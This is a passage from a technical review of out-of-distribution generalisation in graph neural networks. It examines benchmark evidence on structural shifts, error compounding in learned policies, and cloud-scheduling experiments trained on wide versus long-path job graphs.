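EERM keeps the labels *Y* the same in every edited graph. That makes sense for citation graphs if a few extra or missing citations leave a paper's subject unchanged, but much less sense for job graphs. Deleting the middle edge of the chain of eight tasks leaves two chains of four, and the critical path falls from 8 to 4. If the label is the critical path, EERM would still train the network to predict 8, and the network could fit both graphs only by ignoring the edge. Wu and colleagues suggest that the method also suits predictions about whole graphs, but for a scheduler the edges are a large part of what the network has to learn from.

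They also prove that an encoder solves the worst-environment problem if its embeddings keep as much information about the label as possible, and if knowing the environment doesn't help predict the label once you know the embedding. The theorem concerns the real environments. It doesn't show that randomly rewired citations resemble next year's citations, so experiments have to test whether artificial environments are a good substitute.

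### What the experiments changed

In one set of experiments, Wu and colleagues made ten versions each of Cora, a citation network, and Amazon-Photo, a network of products that customers buy together. They used random GNNs to generate labels from the original features, and then to generate spurious features from the labels and the version number. They trained on one version, used another for validation and tested on the remaining eight. EERM beat ordinary training on both datasets. When the researchers removed the spurious features from the input, accuracy on the training set fell much further for the ordinary network than for the one trained with EERM. This is direct evidence that ordinary training uses unreliable features when they are available. But the versions differed only in their features, so these experiments don't test performance on unfamiliar topology. Wu and colleagues even mention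 evidence that in Amazon-Photo a node's neighbours add almost nothing to the information in its own features.

Topology does change in the experiments on social networks. Graph neural networks trained on one community of users of the streaming site Twitch were tested on five others, and EERM improved the score by up to 7.0%. For Facebook, Wu and colleagues trained on the networks of three universities and tested on three others, and did this for three different choices of training universities. The Facebook networks range from 769 to 41,536 nodes and presumably differ in many other ways.

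The Facebook scores are too low to show much. The task has two possible answers, and ordinary training scored between 50.17% and 56.25%. EERM did better in eight of nine comparisons, by at most 3.6 points. Wu and colleagues don't report accuracy on unseen users from the training universities, so a score of 50% on a new university could mean either that the shift made a good model fail or that the model also did poorly on the universities it was trained on.

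The remaining experiments moved forward in time. One used a network of Bitcoin transactions, where the task is to spot illicit ones. EERM raised the F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, by about 10% on average. Both methods got worse after the shutdown of a dark market, and Wu and colleagues comment that the observed data set the limit on what any training method can achieve. The other used OGB-Arxiv, a citation network with 40 subject areas. They trained on papers from before 2011 and measured accuracy, in per cent, on later ones:

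| Network and training | 2014–2016 | 2016–2018 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, ordinary | 42.09 | 39.92 | 36.72 |
| GraphSAGE, EERM | 41.55 | 40.36 | 38.95 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 47.25 | 45.07 | 41.53 |
| GPRGNN, EERM | 49.88 | 48.59 | 44.88 |

GraphSAGE and GPRGNN are two types of GNN. With GraphSAGE, scores fell 5.4 points over the later periods under ordinary training and 2.6 points under EERM. With GPRGNN, EERM started with a higher score than ordinary training, but its score fell nearly as much, by 5.0 points compared with 5.7.

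Topology may well have contributed to these declines, because older papers have had longer to collect citations, so the structure around a paper depends on its age. But vocabulary and the popularity of subjects also change over a decade, and the experiment can't separate their effects from that of topology. The paper is good evidence that GNNs lose accuracy when the data change, and that some of them depend on spurious features. It is weak evidence that a new topology breaks embeddings, because other things change in every experiment where topology does, and none of the six datasets isolates a change in depth, width or branching.

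### Dividing one graph by its structure

*Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, by Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues, divides a graph's nodes by structure alone. The researchers sort the nodes by a single structural property. In the main experiments, they use the half with the highest values for training and in-distribution testing, and the 40% with the lowest values as the shifted test set. The training and shifted test nodes belong to the same graph but differ in their position in it.

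They use three properties:

- Popularity is a node's PageRank, the share of time that a random walk with occasional restarts spends at the node. Training covers the well-connected nodes, and the shifted test covers the periphery.
- Locality is the same measure for a walk that always restarts from the most popular node. Training then covers one region of the graph, and the test covers distant ones.
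- Density is the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that link to each other. A node with $d_i$ neighbours and $\gamma_i$ edges among them has a density of $2\gamma_i / (d_i(d_i-1))$.

Bazhenov and colleagues trained three-layer GNNs in the ordinary way on eight citation, co-authorship and shopping networks. In relative terms, accuracy fell by an average of 4.39% on the popularity split, 13.56% on the locality split and 5.52% on the density split. On the citation network CoraML, for example, accuracy fell from 85.80% to 82.42% on the popularity split, which is 3.4 percentage points, or a relative drop of 3.94%.

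The same kind of structural shift can cause a large drop in accuracy on one graph and almost none on another, which the averages don't show. On the locality split, accuracy fell from 93.73% to 64.73% on Amazon-Photo, but only by about one point on a network of computer science co-authors. On the popularity split, accuracy on the citation network CiteSeer barely fell.

The results also depend on where the cut falls. Bazhenov and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller shares of the nodes outside the training distribution. The average relative drops, in per cent, were:

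| Share of nodes outside the training distribution | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.39 | 13.56 | 5.52 |
| 30% | 3.28 | 4.65 | 6.17 |
| 10% | 6.36 | 1.02 | 10.60 |

The locality drop nearly disappears once the in-distribution region covers 90% of the graph. Distance from the centre apparently does little harm if the training data include enough different regions. The popularity and density drops are largest in the last row, where only the most extreme nodes remain in the test. An average over a broad test set can hide poor results on these few nodes, which may be the ones that matter for a policy.

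The locality split changes the proportions of the classes more than the other two splits do, because papers on the same subject tend to cite one another. Some of the 13.56% drop may come from the change in class proportions rather than the change in structure. The popularity split hardly changes the class proportions in the three datasets where Bazhenov and colleagues checked, so its smaller drop is better evidence about the effect of structure.

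The density split is the hardest to interpret. Plain message passing can't detect triangles, so it can't measure density directly. The low-density half of a graph also mixes nodes that have a single neighbour with hubs whose many neighbours rarely link to each other. Two networks could get the same average score on that half even if one did badly only on the hubs and the other did badly only on the single-neighbour nodes.

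### EERM in later comparisons

Bazhenov and colleagues also ran EERM on these splits, which are a fairer test of a method that edits edges. EERM did worse than in the original paper. Across six datasets, it beat ordinary training on the shifted nodes in 7 of 18 comparisons. This count excludes a seventh dataset because its published scores for ordinary training are identical to another dataset's, evidently a copying error.

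On average, EERM scored 0.6 points below ordinary training on the popularity splits, 2.6 below on locality and 1.4 below on density. The locality average reflects losses of about 11 points on each of the two Amazon networks, though EERM was 4.9 points ahead on CiteSeer and 3.0 ahead on the medical citation network PubMed. Its rank among six training methods also changed with the share of nodes outside the training distribution. With half the nodes outside, EERM ranked slightly above ordinary training on popularity and locality and slightly below it on density. With 30% or 10% outside, the order reversed on all three.

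More recent benchmarks tend to leave EERM out. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025), for example, compares seven other training methods on four datasets from the GOOD benchmark. One of them, Variance Risk Extrapolation, penalises variance across environments as EERM does, but takes the environments from the data instead of creating them. Two of the four shifts are in generated graphs, where one changes the graph's size and the other changes the base graph to which a motif is attached. The other two are in image colour and sentence length, so even here the cleanest structural shifts are in generated data.

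EERM may still help where its assumption holds and small changes to the edges don't change the labels. But its improvements in the original experiments were modest and didn't carry over reliably to shifts in structure.

### Small graphs and large graphs

When each label applies to a whole graph, researchers can split a dataset by graph size. Yehudai and colleagues, whose *d*-patterns describe what a GNN can learn about a node's surroundings, did this with seven real binary classification datasets, four of molecules or proteins and three of social networks. They trained three-layer GNNs on the smaller half of the graphs, holding back a tenth of that half for validation, and tested them on the largest 10% of all the graphs.

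They also measured how much the patterns in small and large graphs differ, using the total variation distance. It is 0 if every pattern is equally common in both groups and 1 if the groups have no pattern in common. The table shows this distance and the average accuracy, in per cent, after ordinary training:

| Dataset | Pattern distance | Small graphs | Large graphs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
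| Deezer (social) | 1.00 | 56.5 | 41.1 | −15.4 |
| Twitch (social) | 1.00 | 69.7 | 60.5 | −9.2 |
| IMDB (social) | 0.99 | 63.2 | 55.9 | −7.3 |
| Proteins | 0.48 | 75.4 | 76.0 | +0.6 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.16 | 75.5 | 65.9 | −9.6 |
| NCI109 (molecules) | 0.16 | 78.4 | 68.9 | −9.5 |
| D&D (proteins) | 0.15 | 71.1 | 76.3 | +5.2 |

Performance fell by between 7 and 15 points on five datasets and did not fall on two. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that poor generalisation to larger graphs is common in real data, which seems right.

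Their explanation fits less well. Accuracy fell on all three social datasets, where almost all the patterns were new. But it fell more on NCI1 and NCI109 than on Twitch, even though most of the patterns in NCI1 and NCI109 were familiar. It didn't fall on the protein graphs, where the pattern distance was three times as large. Across all seven datasets, the correlation between pattern distance and accuracy loss is about 0.47, which could easily arise by chance with so few points. As with generated graphs, the share of unfamiliar patterns predicts the loss poorly.

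The individual figures are also rough. On large graphs, the standard deviation was 8.5 points for Proteins and 6.8 for Deezer. The scores for small graphs may be slightly too high because they come from the validation set, which Yehudai and colleagues also used to decide when to stop training. But they found that, on average across the datasets, a wider gap between training and test sizes led to larger losses.

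The Deezer accuracy of 41.1% is also odd because it is worse than guessing between two answers, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain it. Either the networks learned a rule that usually gives the wrong answer on large graphs, or one answer is much more common among large graphs than among small ones. Bahi counts a change in the balance of labels as a separate kind of shift, alongside changes in size, structure and features. Splitting a dataset by graph size can change all four.

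### From many neighbours to few

The most extensive recent results on degree come from May 2026. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, compare twelve methods on graphs whose nodes come with text, such as a paper's abstract or a product description. For the degree shift, they sort a graph's labelled nodes by degree, train on nodes from the top 60%, and test on the bottom 20%. They did this for thirteen graphs. These are some of the results for GraphSAGE with ordinary training:

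| Graph | Accuracy, high-degree nodes | Accuracy, low-degree nodes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports products | 92.91 | 77.47 | −15.44 |
| Children's books | 60.85 | 45.47 | −15.38 |
| Photo products | 84.76 | 71.50 | −13.26 |
| History books | 84.79 | 82.64 | −2.15 |
| Amazon ratings | 41.27 | 44.15 | +2.89 |

The same network, trained the same way, lost 15 points of accuracy on one graph of books and 2 on another. Low degree alone therefore isn't enough to predict how much accuracy a GNN will lose.

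Pretraining on other graphs doesn't solve the problem either. Guo and colleagues test five "graph foundation models", which train on a shared collection of graphs before they adapt to a specific task. One of them, GFT, lost 1.4 points on PubMed and 17.9 on the arXiv citation network, even though both graphs were in its pretraining collection. GraphMAE, a smaller model that learns by reconstructing hidden node features, had the smallest average drop of any method on the six graphs that Guo and colleagues highlight, but it still lost 6.75 points.

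Some of these losses would occur without any shift. A node with one neighbour gives a GNN less information than a node with fifty, so its label is harder to predict regardless of the training data. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues trained on the usual splits, without holding back low-degree nodes, and compared the highest- and lowest-degree fifths of the test nodes. Most methods were still more accurate on the high-degree fifth. GFT's gap was 14.6 points on WikiCS, a graph of web pages, and 3.6 on the graph of photo products. Measuring the effect of unfamiliarity alone would require testing the same low-degree nodes twice, once after training that included such nodes and once after training that didn't. The headline figures for the degree shift don't come from that comparison, and neither do those for Bazhenov and colleagues' popularity split.

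Both of those splits also go from many neighbours in training to few in testing. For policies, the opposite direction is at least as important, because a scheduler trained on narrow jobs may have to run wide ones. A network that performs well with fewer neighbours could still fail when extra ones inflate its sums.

Guo and colleagues found that losing neighbours can have only a mild effect. They trained on the full graph and removed half the edges at random before testing, which roughly halves the average degree. Averaged over four graphs, the graph attention network lost only 1.5 points of accuracy. This type of GNN takes a weighted average over neighbours, and a random half of the neighbours has about the same average as the whole. The nodes' text also stays intact, and it often indicates the answer by itself. A sum aggregator working on tasks with nearly identical features would have neither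 protection.

### Structure and features together

Guo and colleagues tested a structural shift that chemists care about. They split two molecular datasets both at random and by scaffold, the core of rings and links that remains when the side chains are removed. In the scaffold split, no core appears in both training and test molecules. The score is the chance, in per cent, that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50 is no better than guessing. On BACE, the graph attention network scored 62.9 with the random split and 48.1 with the scaffold split, while GraphSAGE fell from 66.7 to 56.9. On Tox21, their scores fell by 7.4 and 6.0 points, respectively.

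A new scaffold changes how atoms and bonds are arranged, but it can also change which atoms appear and the share of positive examples. This matters because a change in features alone can make predictions much worse. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure*, tested this on generated graphs where every node linked to its five nearest neighbours in feature space. They moved the features by about five standard deviations and increased their spread, but kept the formula for the labels the same. The mean squared error of four GNNs rose by a factor of 48 to 316. That figure is inflated because larger features also produce larger labels here, but the correlation between predictions and labels also fell, from 0.75–0.84 to 0.23 or less.

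Yan and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme shift of five standard deviations. Still, the networks failed even though the number of neighbours used to build the graph stayed the same. When features and structure change together, as they do with new scaffolds, new universities or later years of arXiv, a fall in accuracy doesn't show which change caused it.

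## How a faulty embedding becomes a wrong action

The argument that an encoder's failures carry over to the policy has three steps: the encoder produces faulty embeddings for an unfamiliar graph, the faulty embeddings change the action, and the changed action makes the result worse. Hattay and colleagues make this argument when they attribute their scheduler's losses to structural mismatches that disrupt message passing. The theorems and benchmarks support the first step. Whether the other two hold depends on the scorer and the problem.

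### What the encoder loses

If a scorer receives only embeddings, two states with identical embeddings get identical action probabilities, and retraining the scorer cannot change this. The same is true of two tasks with identical embeddings within one state.

Suppose two machines must run three chains of 8, 8 and 24 tasks, and each task takes one unit of time. The best schedule runs the long chain continuously from the start and finishes at time 24. If both machines begin with the short chains, the long one starts at time 8 and finishes at time 32. A three-layer network gives the first task of every chain the same embedding, so the policy can only pick two of the three at random, and one time in three it picks both short chains.

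The loss is permanent only if nothing bypasses the encoder. *My Body is a Cage* (Kurin et al., 2020) passes the raw features of each robot limb directly to the last part of the controller, alongside the embedding. If each task's features included the amount of work downstream of it, a similar bypass would be enough to identify the long chain. The loss also doesn't matter on a single machine, because the order of the chains doesn't affect the makespan.

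### How far the scores have to move

More often, the embeddings of two actions still differ but are wrong. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the scores of the best two actions with a sound encoder, and let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the errors that the faulty embeddings add. A policy that always takes the highest score switches from the first action to the second only if

$$\Delta_2 - \Delta_1 > q_1 - q_2$$

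An error that raises every action's score by the same amount changes neither the policy's choice nor the action probabilities. If every score is off by less than half the gap between the top two, the policy still chooses the same action.

The encoder gives the fan a critical path of 13 instead of 3, so a policy wrongly prefers the fan to a chain of 8. This happens because the error of 10 is larger than the true gap of 5. Against a chain of 20, the true gap is 17, so the policy chooses correctly despite the same faulty embedding.

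Errors can also change the actions' probabilities without changing their ranking. If wider neighbourhoods multiply scores of 1 and 2 by ten, the probabilities go from about 0.27 and 0.73 to about 0.00005 and 0.99995. A policy that takes the highest-scoring action behaves as before, but one that samples its actions almost never picks the other. This also slows further training with REINFORCE, because the gradient of the preferred action's log-probability with respect to its own score falls from about 0.27 to 0.00005. If the scores instead shrink to 0.1 and 0.2, the probabilities become about 0.475 and 0.525, and a sampling policy chooses almost at random.

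The ranking can change when scores grow at different rates. Let *x* be a number that rises with a task's degree, and let two actions have scores of 2*x* and *x* + 3. At *x* = 2 the scores are 4 and 5, so the second action ranks higher. At *x* = 10 they are 20 and 13, and the first action is chosen with a probability of about 0.999. The scores cross at *x* = 3, so the reversal would not appear in training if *x* never exceeded 2 there. The reversal may be right, since a task with many children might deserve to go first, but training would not have tested it.

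Scores of this form are realistic, because ReLU networks continue in nearly straight lines outside their training range. When Xu and colleagues fitted lines to such networks' predictions outside that range, the lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. Far enough out, the action whose score has the largest slope therefore has the highest score. They also found that if one input had stayed constant during training, networks extrapolated poorly even when the right answer was linear. A scorer trained on chains has such an input if it uses each task's number of children, which is 1 for every task except the last.

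### What one wrong action leads to

A policy's action affects which state comes next, so an early mistake can lead to states that were absent from training. The standard result on this comes from imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

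$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here *J* is the expected total cost over *T* steps, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the share of states on the expert's path where the policy picks a different action from the expert. A mistake can occur at any of the *T* steps and can add up to 1 to the cost of as many as *T* steps, which gives the factor of *T*².

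The quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Suppose a policy should output 0 a hundred times in a row. At each step it repeats its previous output, but with probability 0.001 it flips that output by mistake. After one flip, every output is wrong until another flip undoes it. The expected number of wrong outputs is about 4.7, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only one output.

If the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes, the bound becomes linear:

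$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

In this version, ε is the error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches, and *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the example with three chains, the cost is 1 for each unit of time until the work is done. If both machines run short chains for one step before the expert takes over, the makespan is 25 instead of 24. After eight such steps, it is 32. Each mistake adds one unit, so *u* is 1 and the errors add up without compounding. Schedulers that can't move a running task have a larger *u*, because a long task started on a slow machine has to finish there.

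*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that a policy's shortfall in total reward relative to the expert grows at most linearly with the number of steps when the expert is deterministic, the policy uses the same weights at every step, and some setting of those weights reproduces the expert exactly. Training must also use the logarithmic loss, which penalises low probability on the expert's action. If the total reward stays within a fixed range regardless of the number of steps, the bound on the shortfall does not depend on the number of steps. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, normalised results did not get worse as tasks got longer.

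The worst case is much worse when actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint or the power drawn from a battery. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that damp out small disturbances on their own. The result covers smooth, deterministic policies learned only from an expert's recorded actions. In a simulation of one such system, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any learned policy. Errors stay limited if the expert's data cover the possible states widely enough.

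None of these results covers a change of graph. Foster and colleagues assume that the policy works in the environment where the expert gave its demonstrations. To apply the bound with *T*² to new graphs, ε has to be the error rate on those graphs, which can be high even when the error rate on the training graphs is low. Many schedulers, including Decima, are also trained by reinforcement learning on the states they reach themselves, so their training includes recovering from their own mistakes on familiar jobs. On a new kind of job, they may reach states they have never had to recover from. How much this harms performance depends mainly on *u*, which is a property of the problem and not of the network.

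### When the value estimate fails too

Many policies are trained alongside a critic, a network that estimates total future reward. In Hattay and colleagues' scheduler, the critic and the policy share one encoder, and the critic receives the average of all the node embeddings, so an error in the embeddings affects both. The critic doesn't choose actions after training, so its errors do no direct harm. But it's unreliable for detecting the policy's errors, because it could predict a makespan of 24 for the three chains while the policy is producing a schedule that takes 32.

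The critic matters more if training continues on the new graphs. Its estimates then help determine which actions the training algorithm treats as better than expected, and its own training targets include its estimates for later states. A faulty embedding can therefore distort the signal meant to correct the policy. Kurin and colleagues use separate encoders, which stop a fault in one from passing directly to the other, but both still process the same unfamiliar graphs and can fail together.

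### Which states training visits

The shape of the training graphs can harm a policy even when the encoder is perfect. Ross and colleagues write $d_\pi$ for the average distribution of states that a policy $\pi$ visits over a run. Reinforcement learning draws its training examples from this distribution, so a policy gets the most practice in states it visits often and none in states it never visits.

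Suppose a scheduler only has to choose which task runs next. If it trains on one chain of tasks at a time, exactly one task is ready at every step. The softmax gives that task a probability of 1 whatever its score, so the gradient of its log-probability is zero and REINFORCE never adjusts the scorer. Even if the encoder returned the exact critical path for every task, the scorer might still prefer the task with the shortest one. This fault would first appear when several tasks are ready at once.

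A scheduler that also chooses machines has a choice to make at every step of the chain, so it would learn which machine suits a task, but not which of several ready tasks should go first. Hattay and colleagues use state visitation to explain why schedulers trained on jobs of different shapes have different priorities.

### Bad schedules that look normal

A scheduler usually can't produce an invalid schedule, however bad its embeddings are. Hattay and colleagues mask every pair of task and machine that would break a rule, for instance because the task isn't ready or the machine lacks memory. The softmax runs only over the remaining pairs, so every job finishes, every task waits for its parents, and no machine exceeds its capacity.

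The mask only checks whether an action is allowed, so a bad action can pass. In the example with three chains, every schedule that never leaves a machine idle while a task is ready takes between 24 and 32 units. The worst of them takes a third longer than necessary and raises no error. An operator who sees only that the job took 32 units can't tell whether it needed that long or a bad decision delayed it. To detect the loss, the operator needs another result to compare it with, such as that of a simple scheduling rule on the same job.

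When a task allows few actions, a policy with useless embeddings may still do nearly as well as the best policy. A small drop in performance on unfamiliar graphs is therefore weak evidence that the encoder represents them well.

### Finding the faulty part

Retraining one part of a policy at a time can help locate a fault. All such tests need a reference, usually a policy trained from scratch on the new graphs.

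One test is to freeze the encoder and retrain only the scorer on the new graphs. If the policy then matches the reference, the embeddings still held the necessary information and the old scorer was using them incorrectly. If the policy falls short even with a large scorer and plenty of training, the encoder has probably lost information.

The reverse test, which retrains only the encoder, is harder to interpret. If it succeeds, the old scorer can work on the new graphs given suitable embeddings. Success doesn't prove that the old encoder was at fault, because a flexible encoder can learn to compensate for a bad scorer. If the scorer ranks tasks backwards, for example, the encoder only has to reverse the sign of its output.

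Another test is to compare the policy with one that ignores the edges. If both do equally well on the training graphs and their performance drops by the same amount on the new ones, message passing along unfamiliar edges probably didn't cause the drop. The new graphs may instead have unfamiliar features or be harder.

Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, ran the first of these tests on a prediction task. They trained two types of graph neural network to count small patterns, such as triangles. In theory, both types can count patterns that plain message passing can't. Both failed on graphs from a different distribution than the training set. Retraining the last layers, which turn the graph's embedding into a count, did not entirely solve the problem. So at least part of the fault lay in the embeddings, which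 either lacked the needed information or held it in a form that a small network couldn't decode.

The output layers can also be at fault. In *Investigating Out-of-Distribution Generalization of GNNs*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed one component at a time in a graph convolutional network and compared the results on 11 datasets from the GOOD benchmark. A separate linear layer after the last round of message passing tended to lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. Replacing the encoder's fixed average over neighbours with attention also improved accuracy on 10 of the 11 datasets. But they trained each version from scratch, and without the final linear layer, the last message-passing layer has to produce the answer. So the comparison shows that the design of the output layer matters, but not that a given network's embeddings were sound.

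### Robots with different bodies

The longest-running dispute over whether a policy uses its graph at all is in robot control. A robot's body forms a graph in which each limb is a node and each joint is an edge. The policy takes each limb's position and speed as input and outputs a torque for each joint. Earlier researchers credited the success of such policies to their use of the body's structure.

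Kurin and colleagues tested this by giving the wrong graph to two existing designs: NerveNet, which passes messages between neighbouring limbs, and Shared Modular Policies (SMP), which passes them up and down the body's tree. They replaced the body's graph with either a star, where every other limb links to one central limb, or a line. Both designs did as well with the star as with the true graph. SMP did worse with the line, but NerveNet did not.

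Kurin and colleagues then built Amorpheus, a transformer in which every limb can attend to every other, regardless of how the limbs are joined. It clearly outperformed SMP, and did better than both designs on a set of five different walking robots. They suggest that the difficulty of passing messages over several steps outweighs any benefit from the body's structure.

A body's structure may still be useful to a policy despite these results. The features already include each limb's type and its position relative to the torso, so a policy without edges still has much of the information about the body. The star also puts every pair of limbs within two steps of each other, so it shortens the routes between limbs as well as removing the structure. And most of the comparisons use bodies that the policies trained on, so they provide little evidence about new ones.

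*GCNT* (Luo, Yao and Xiao, 2025) is designed to keep both advantages. A GNN first computes a description of the body from its limb types and joints, and a transformer then lets all limbs exchange their current states directly. On the humanoid robots, which have the most limbs, removing any one of the model's structural parts lowered performance, though it stayed above that of Amorpheus.

They also tested four designs on bodies that were absent from training. SWAT is an earlier transformer that includes structural information. The figures are average total rewards, so higher is better:

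| New body | GCNT | SWAT | Amorpheus | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 3 limbs | 171 | 417 | 651 | 142 |
| Walker, 6 limbs | 2,933 | 935 | 1,463 | 1,424 |
| Humanoid, 7 limbs | 3,509 | 2,464 | 883 | 1,056 |
| Humanoid, 8 limbs | 3,332 | 958 | 1,598 | 304 |
| Cheetah, 3 limbs | 96 | −157 | 87 | 211 |
| Cheetah, 5 limbs | 2,440 | 986 | 2,245 | 2,149 |
| Cheetah, 6 limbs | 4,780 | 3,252 | 4,322 | 4,726 |

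GCNT did best on five of the seven bodies, so using structure can help on new graphs. But SWAT also uses structure, and it did worse than Amorpheus on six of the seven. Performance seems to depend more on how a policy encodes structure than on whether it encodes it at all.

Luo and colleagues have a plausible explanation for SWAT's results. SWAT numbers limbs in the order a traversal of the body reaches them, so the same type of limb can get different numbers in different robots. When Luo and colleagues plotted the structural embeddings from several kinds of robots, limbs with similar functions lay close together for GCNT and far apart for SWAT. This fits the idea that a policy transfers badly when its embeddings change meaning from one graph to the next, but the plot doesn't prove it because the two designs also differ in other ways.

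The table also omits the reward of a policy trained on each new body, so readers can't tell how much of a low score comes from the shift. For example, all four designs scored poorly on the cheetah with three limbs, but that body may be unable to run well.

In *Efficient Morphology-Aware Policy Transfer to New Embodiments*, Przystupa, Tang and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the parts of a policy separately. They trained transformers on 100 bodies, then trained each policy for five million more steps on one of six new bodies, on three kinds of terrain. In different runs they retrained only the input layer, only the decoder (the part that turns each limb's embedding into a torque), only the last transformer block, or the whole network.

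Retraining the decoder alone helped, so the embeddings of the new bodies still held information that the old decoder did not fully use. Retraining the last block helped substantially more, and retraining everything generally worked best, which suggests that some of the shortfall arose before the decoder. Yet a small network that altered only the inputs, with the policy frozen, did about as well as retraining the decoder. Changes in very different places can therefore compensate for the same shortfall, so an improvement after retraining one part doesn't show that the fault was there. The last block also has more weights than the decoder, and performance generally rose with the number of weights retrained. An experiment would have to retrain the same number of weights in each part to separate the effect of which part is retrained from the effect of how many weights are.

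## Scheduling policies tested on job graphs of another shape

A direct way to test whether an unfamiliar graph shape harms a policy is to train one policy on each of two shapes, then run both policies on both shapes. Hattay and colleagues did this with cloud computing schedulers in April 2026. They built on Wu and colleagues' 2022 paper and on their own earlier comparison, in which a learned scheduler did very well on some jobs but worse than basic scheduling rules on others.

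### Two shapes of job, four sets of machines

The wide jobs are shallow, with many tasks side by side and a parallelism ratio far above 1. The long-critical-path jobs ("long-path" for short) are deep chains with a few side branches and a ratio close to 1. The scheduler handles one job at a time. At each step it picks a ready task and a machine to run it, and the task stays on that machine. Several tasks can share a machine if it has enough processor cores and memory.

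The machines come in four regimes:

- **Equal speed:** all machines are equally fast, but some draw more power.
- **Equal power:** all machines draw the same power, but the fastest is five times as fast as the slowest.
- **Aligned:** faster machines also use less energy for the same work.
- **Non-aligned:** fast machines use a lot of energy and slow ones use little, so saving time can cost energy.

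The encoder is a three-layer graph isomorphism network, which uses a sum aggregator. Its graph contains both tasks and machines. Edges link tasks that depend on each other and link each task to every machine that can run it. A small network then scores each task-machine pair.

After each decision, the reward is the relative fall in estimated final makespan and estimated energy, weighted equally. To estimate the makespan, the training environment completes the rest of the job with a greedy rule that puts each task where it will finish soonest. It estimates the energy in a similar way. For each regime, Hattay and colleagues trained one specialist on ten wide jobs and another on ten long-path jobs, for two million steps each. They then tested each specialist on new jobs of both shapes.

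| Machines | Test jobs | Makespan, long-path specialist | Makespan, wide specialist | Energy, long-path specialist | Energy, wide specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | Long-path | 2.08 | 2.08 | 52.87 | 51.00 |
| Equal speed | Wide | 0.70 | 0.70 | 58.92 | 57.11 |
| Equal power | Long-path | 3.48 | 3.62 | 21.76 | 21.76 |
| Equal power | Wide | 1.26 | 1.27 | 24.34 | 24.34 |
| Aligned | Long-path | 4.07 | 4.05 | 51.58 | 50.91 |
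| Aligned | Wide | 1.39 | 1.37 | 58.31 | 56.98 |
| Non-aligned | Long-path | 3.04 | 3.14 | 52.34 | 50.87 |
| Non-aligned | Wide | 1.17 | 1.18 | 58.45 | 56.72 |

### Familiar jobs bring little advantage

The specialist trained on the matching shape has the shorter makespan in three of the eight comparisons, the longer one in three, and ties in two. The counts for energy are the same. If unfamiliar shapes harmed these policies, the matching specialist should usually do better. On average, schedules from the specialist facing an unfamiliar shape take 0.8% longer and use 0.1% more energy. The largest gap in the table is 4.0%, for the wide specialist's makespan on long-path jobs when all machines draw equal power.

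Adding the two percentages, as the equal weights in the reward suggest, gives slightly more support to the claim that shape matters. The matching specialist then does better in five of the eight cases, and its average advantage over all eight is 0.9 percentage points. But two of the makespan results differ by only 0.01, the smallest difference the table can show, and the table doesn't include the spread over repeated training runs.

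The ties come from the design of the experiment. Hattay and colleagues scale each job so that its widest level fits on the machines at once. When all machines are equally fast, any sensible schedule then has a makespan equal to the length of the critical path. They also expect energy to be nearly constant when all machines draw the same power. That would follow if every machine used the same energy per unit of work, but at equal power a slower machine should run for longer and use more. The reasoning is therefore doubtful, although the measured energies match the expectation.

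The remaining differences depend mostly on which specialist is running. The wide specialist uses less energy in all six comparisons that aren't ties, on both familiar and unfamiliar jobs. The long-path specialist is faster in four of the six comparisons where makespans differ, and two of those four are on wide jobs, which it wasn't trained on.

The wide specialist's results do suggest that job shape may matter. On long-path jobs, it is 4.0% slower than its rival in the equal-power regime and 3.3% slower in the non-aligned regime, but on wide jobs it is less than 1% slower in both. The cause could be unfamiliar embeddings, or it could be a tendency to use slow machines. Using slow machines delays a deep job more because most of its tasks are on the critical path, where each delay adds to the makespan. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

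### What the experiment says about message passing

In their abstract, Hattay and colleagues blame disrupted message passing for a loss in performance, but the table shows no consistent loss, and they don't measure any embeddings. The study's design would also make such a disruption hard to detect.

Tasks don't queue in this experiment, because every ready task can start at once on some machine. The order in which the scheduler picks tasks therefore matters only when several of them compete for the same good machine. A wrong estimate of the critical path does most harm when tasks have to wait and the policy sends the wrong one first. Here, the main decision is which machine to use, and the input features include the machines' speed and power. Hattay and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect different behaviour when several long chains compete for the same fast machines.

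Much of the encoder's graph also stays the same when the job's shape changes. Suppose four machines can each run all the tasks in the chain of eight or the fan of eight. Either job then has 32 edges between tasks and machines, while the chain adds only seven dependency edges and the fan twelve. The highest degree of any task is 6 in the chain and 10 in the fan, compared with 2 and 6 without the machines. Any two tasks that can run on the same machine are also at most two steps apart, so three layers can carry information between the ends of even a long chain, though only after mixing it with information from all the other tasks that machine can run.

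In two regimes, the policy trained on long-path jobs unexpectedly finished wide jobs about 1% sooner than the policy trained on wide jobs. Node degrees go up when the long-path policy is run on wide jobs, and that is the change that should give a sum aggregator the most trouble.

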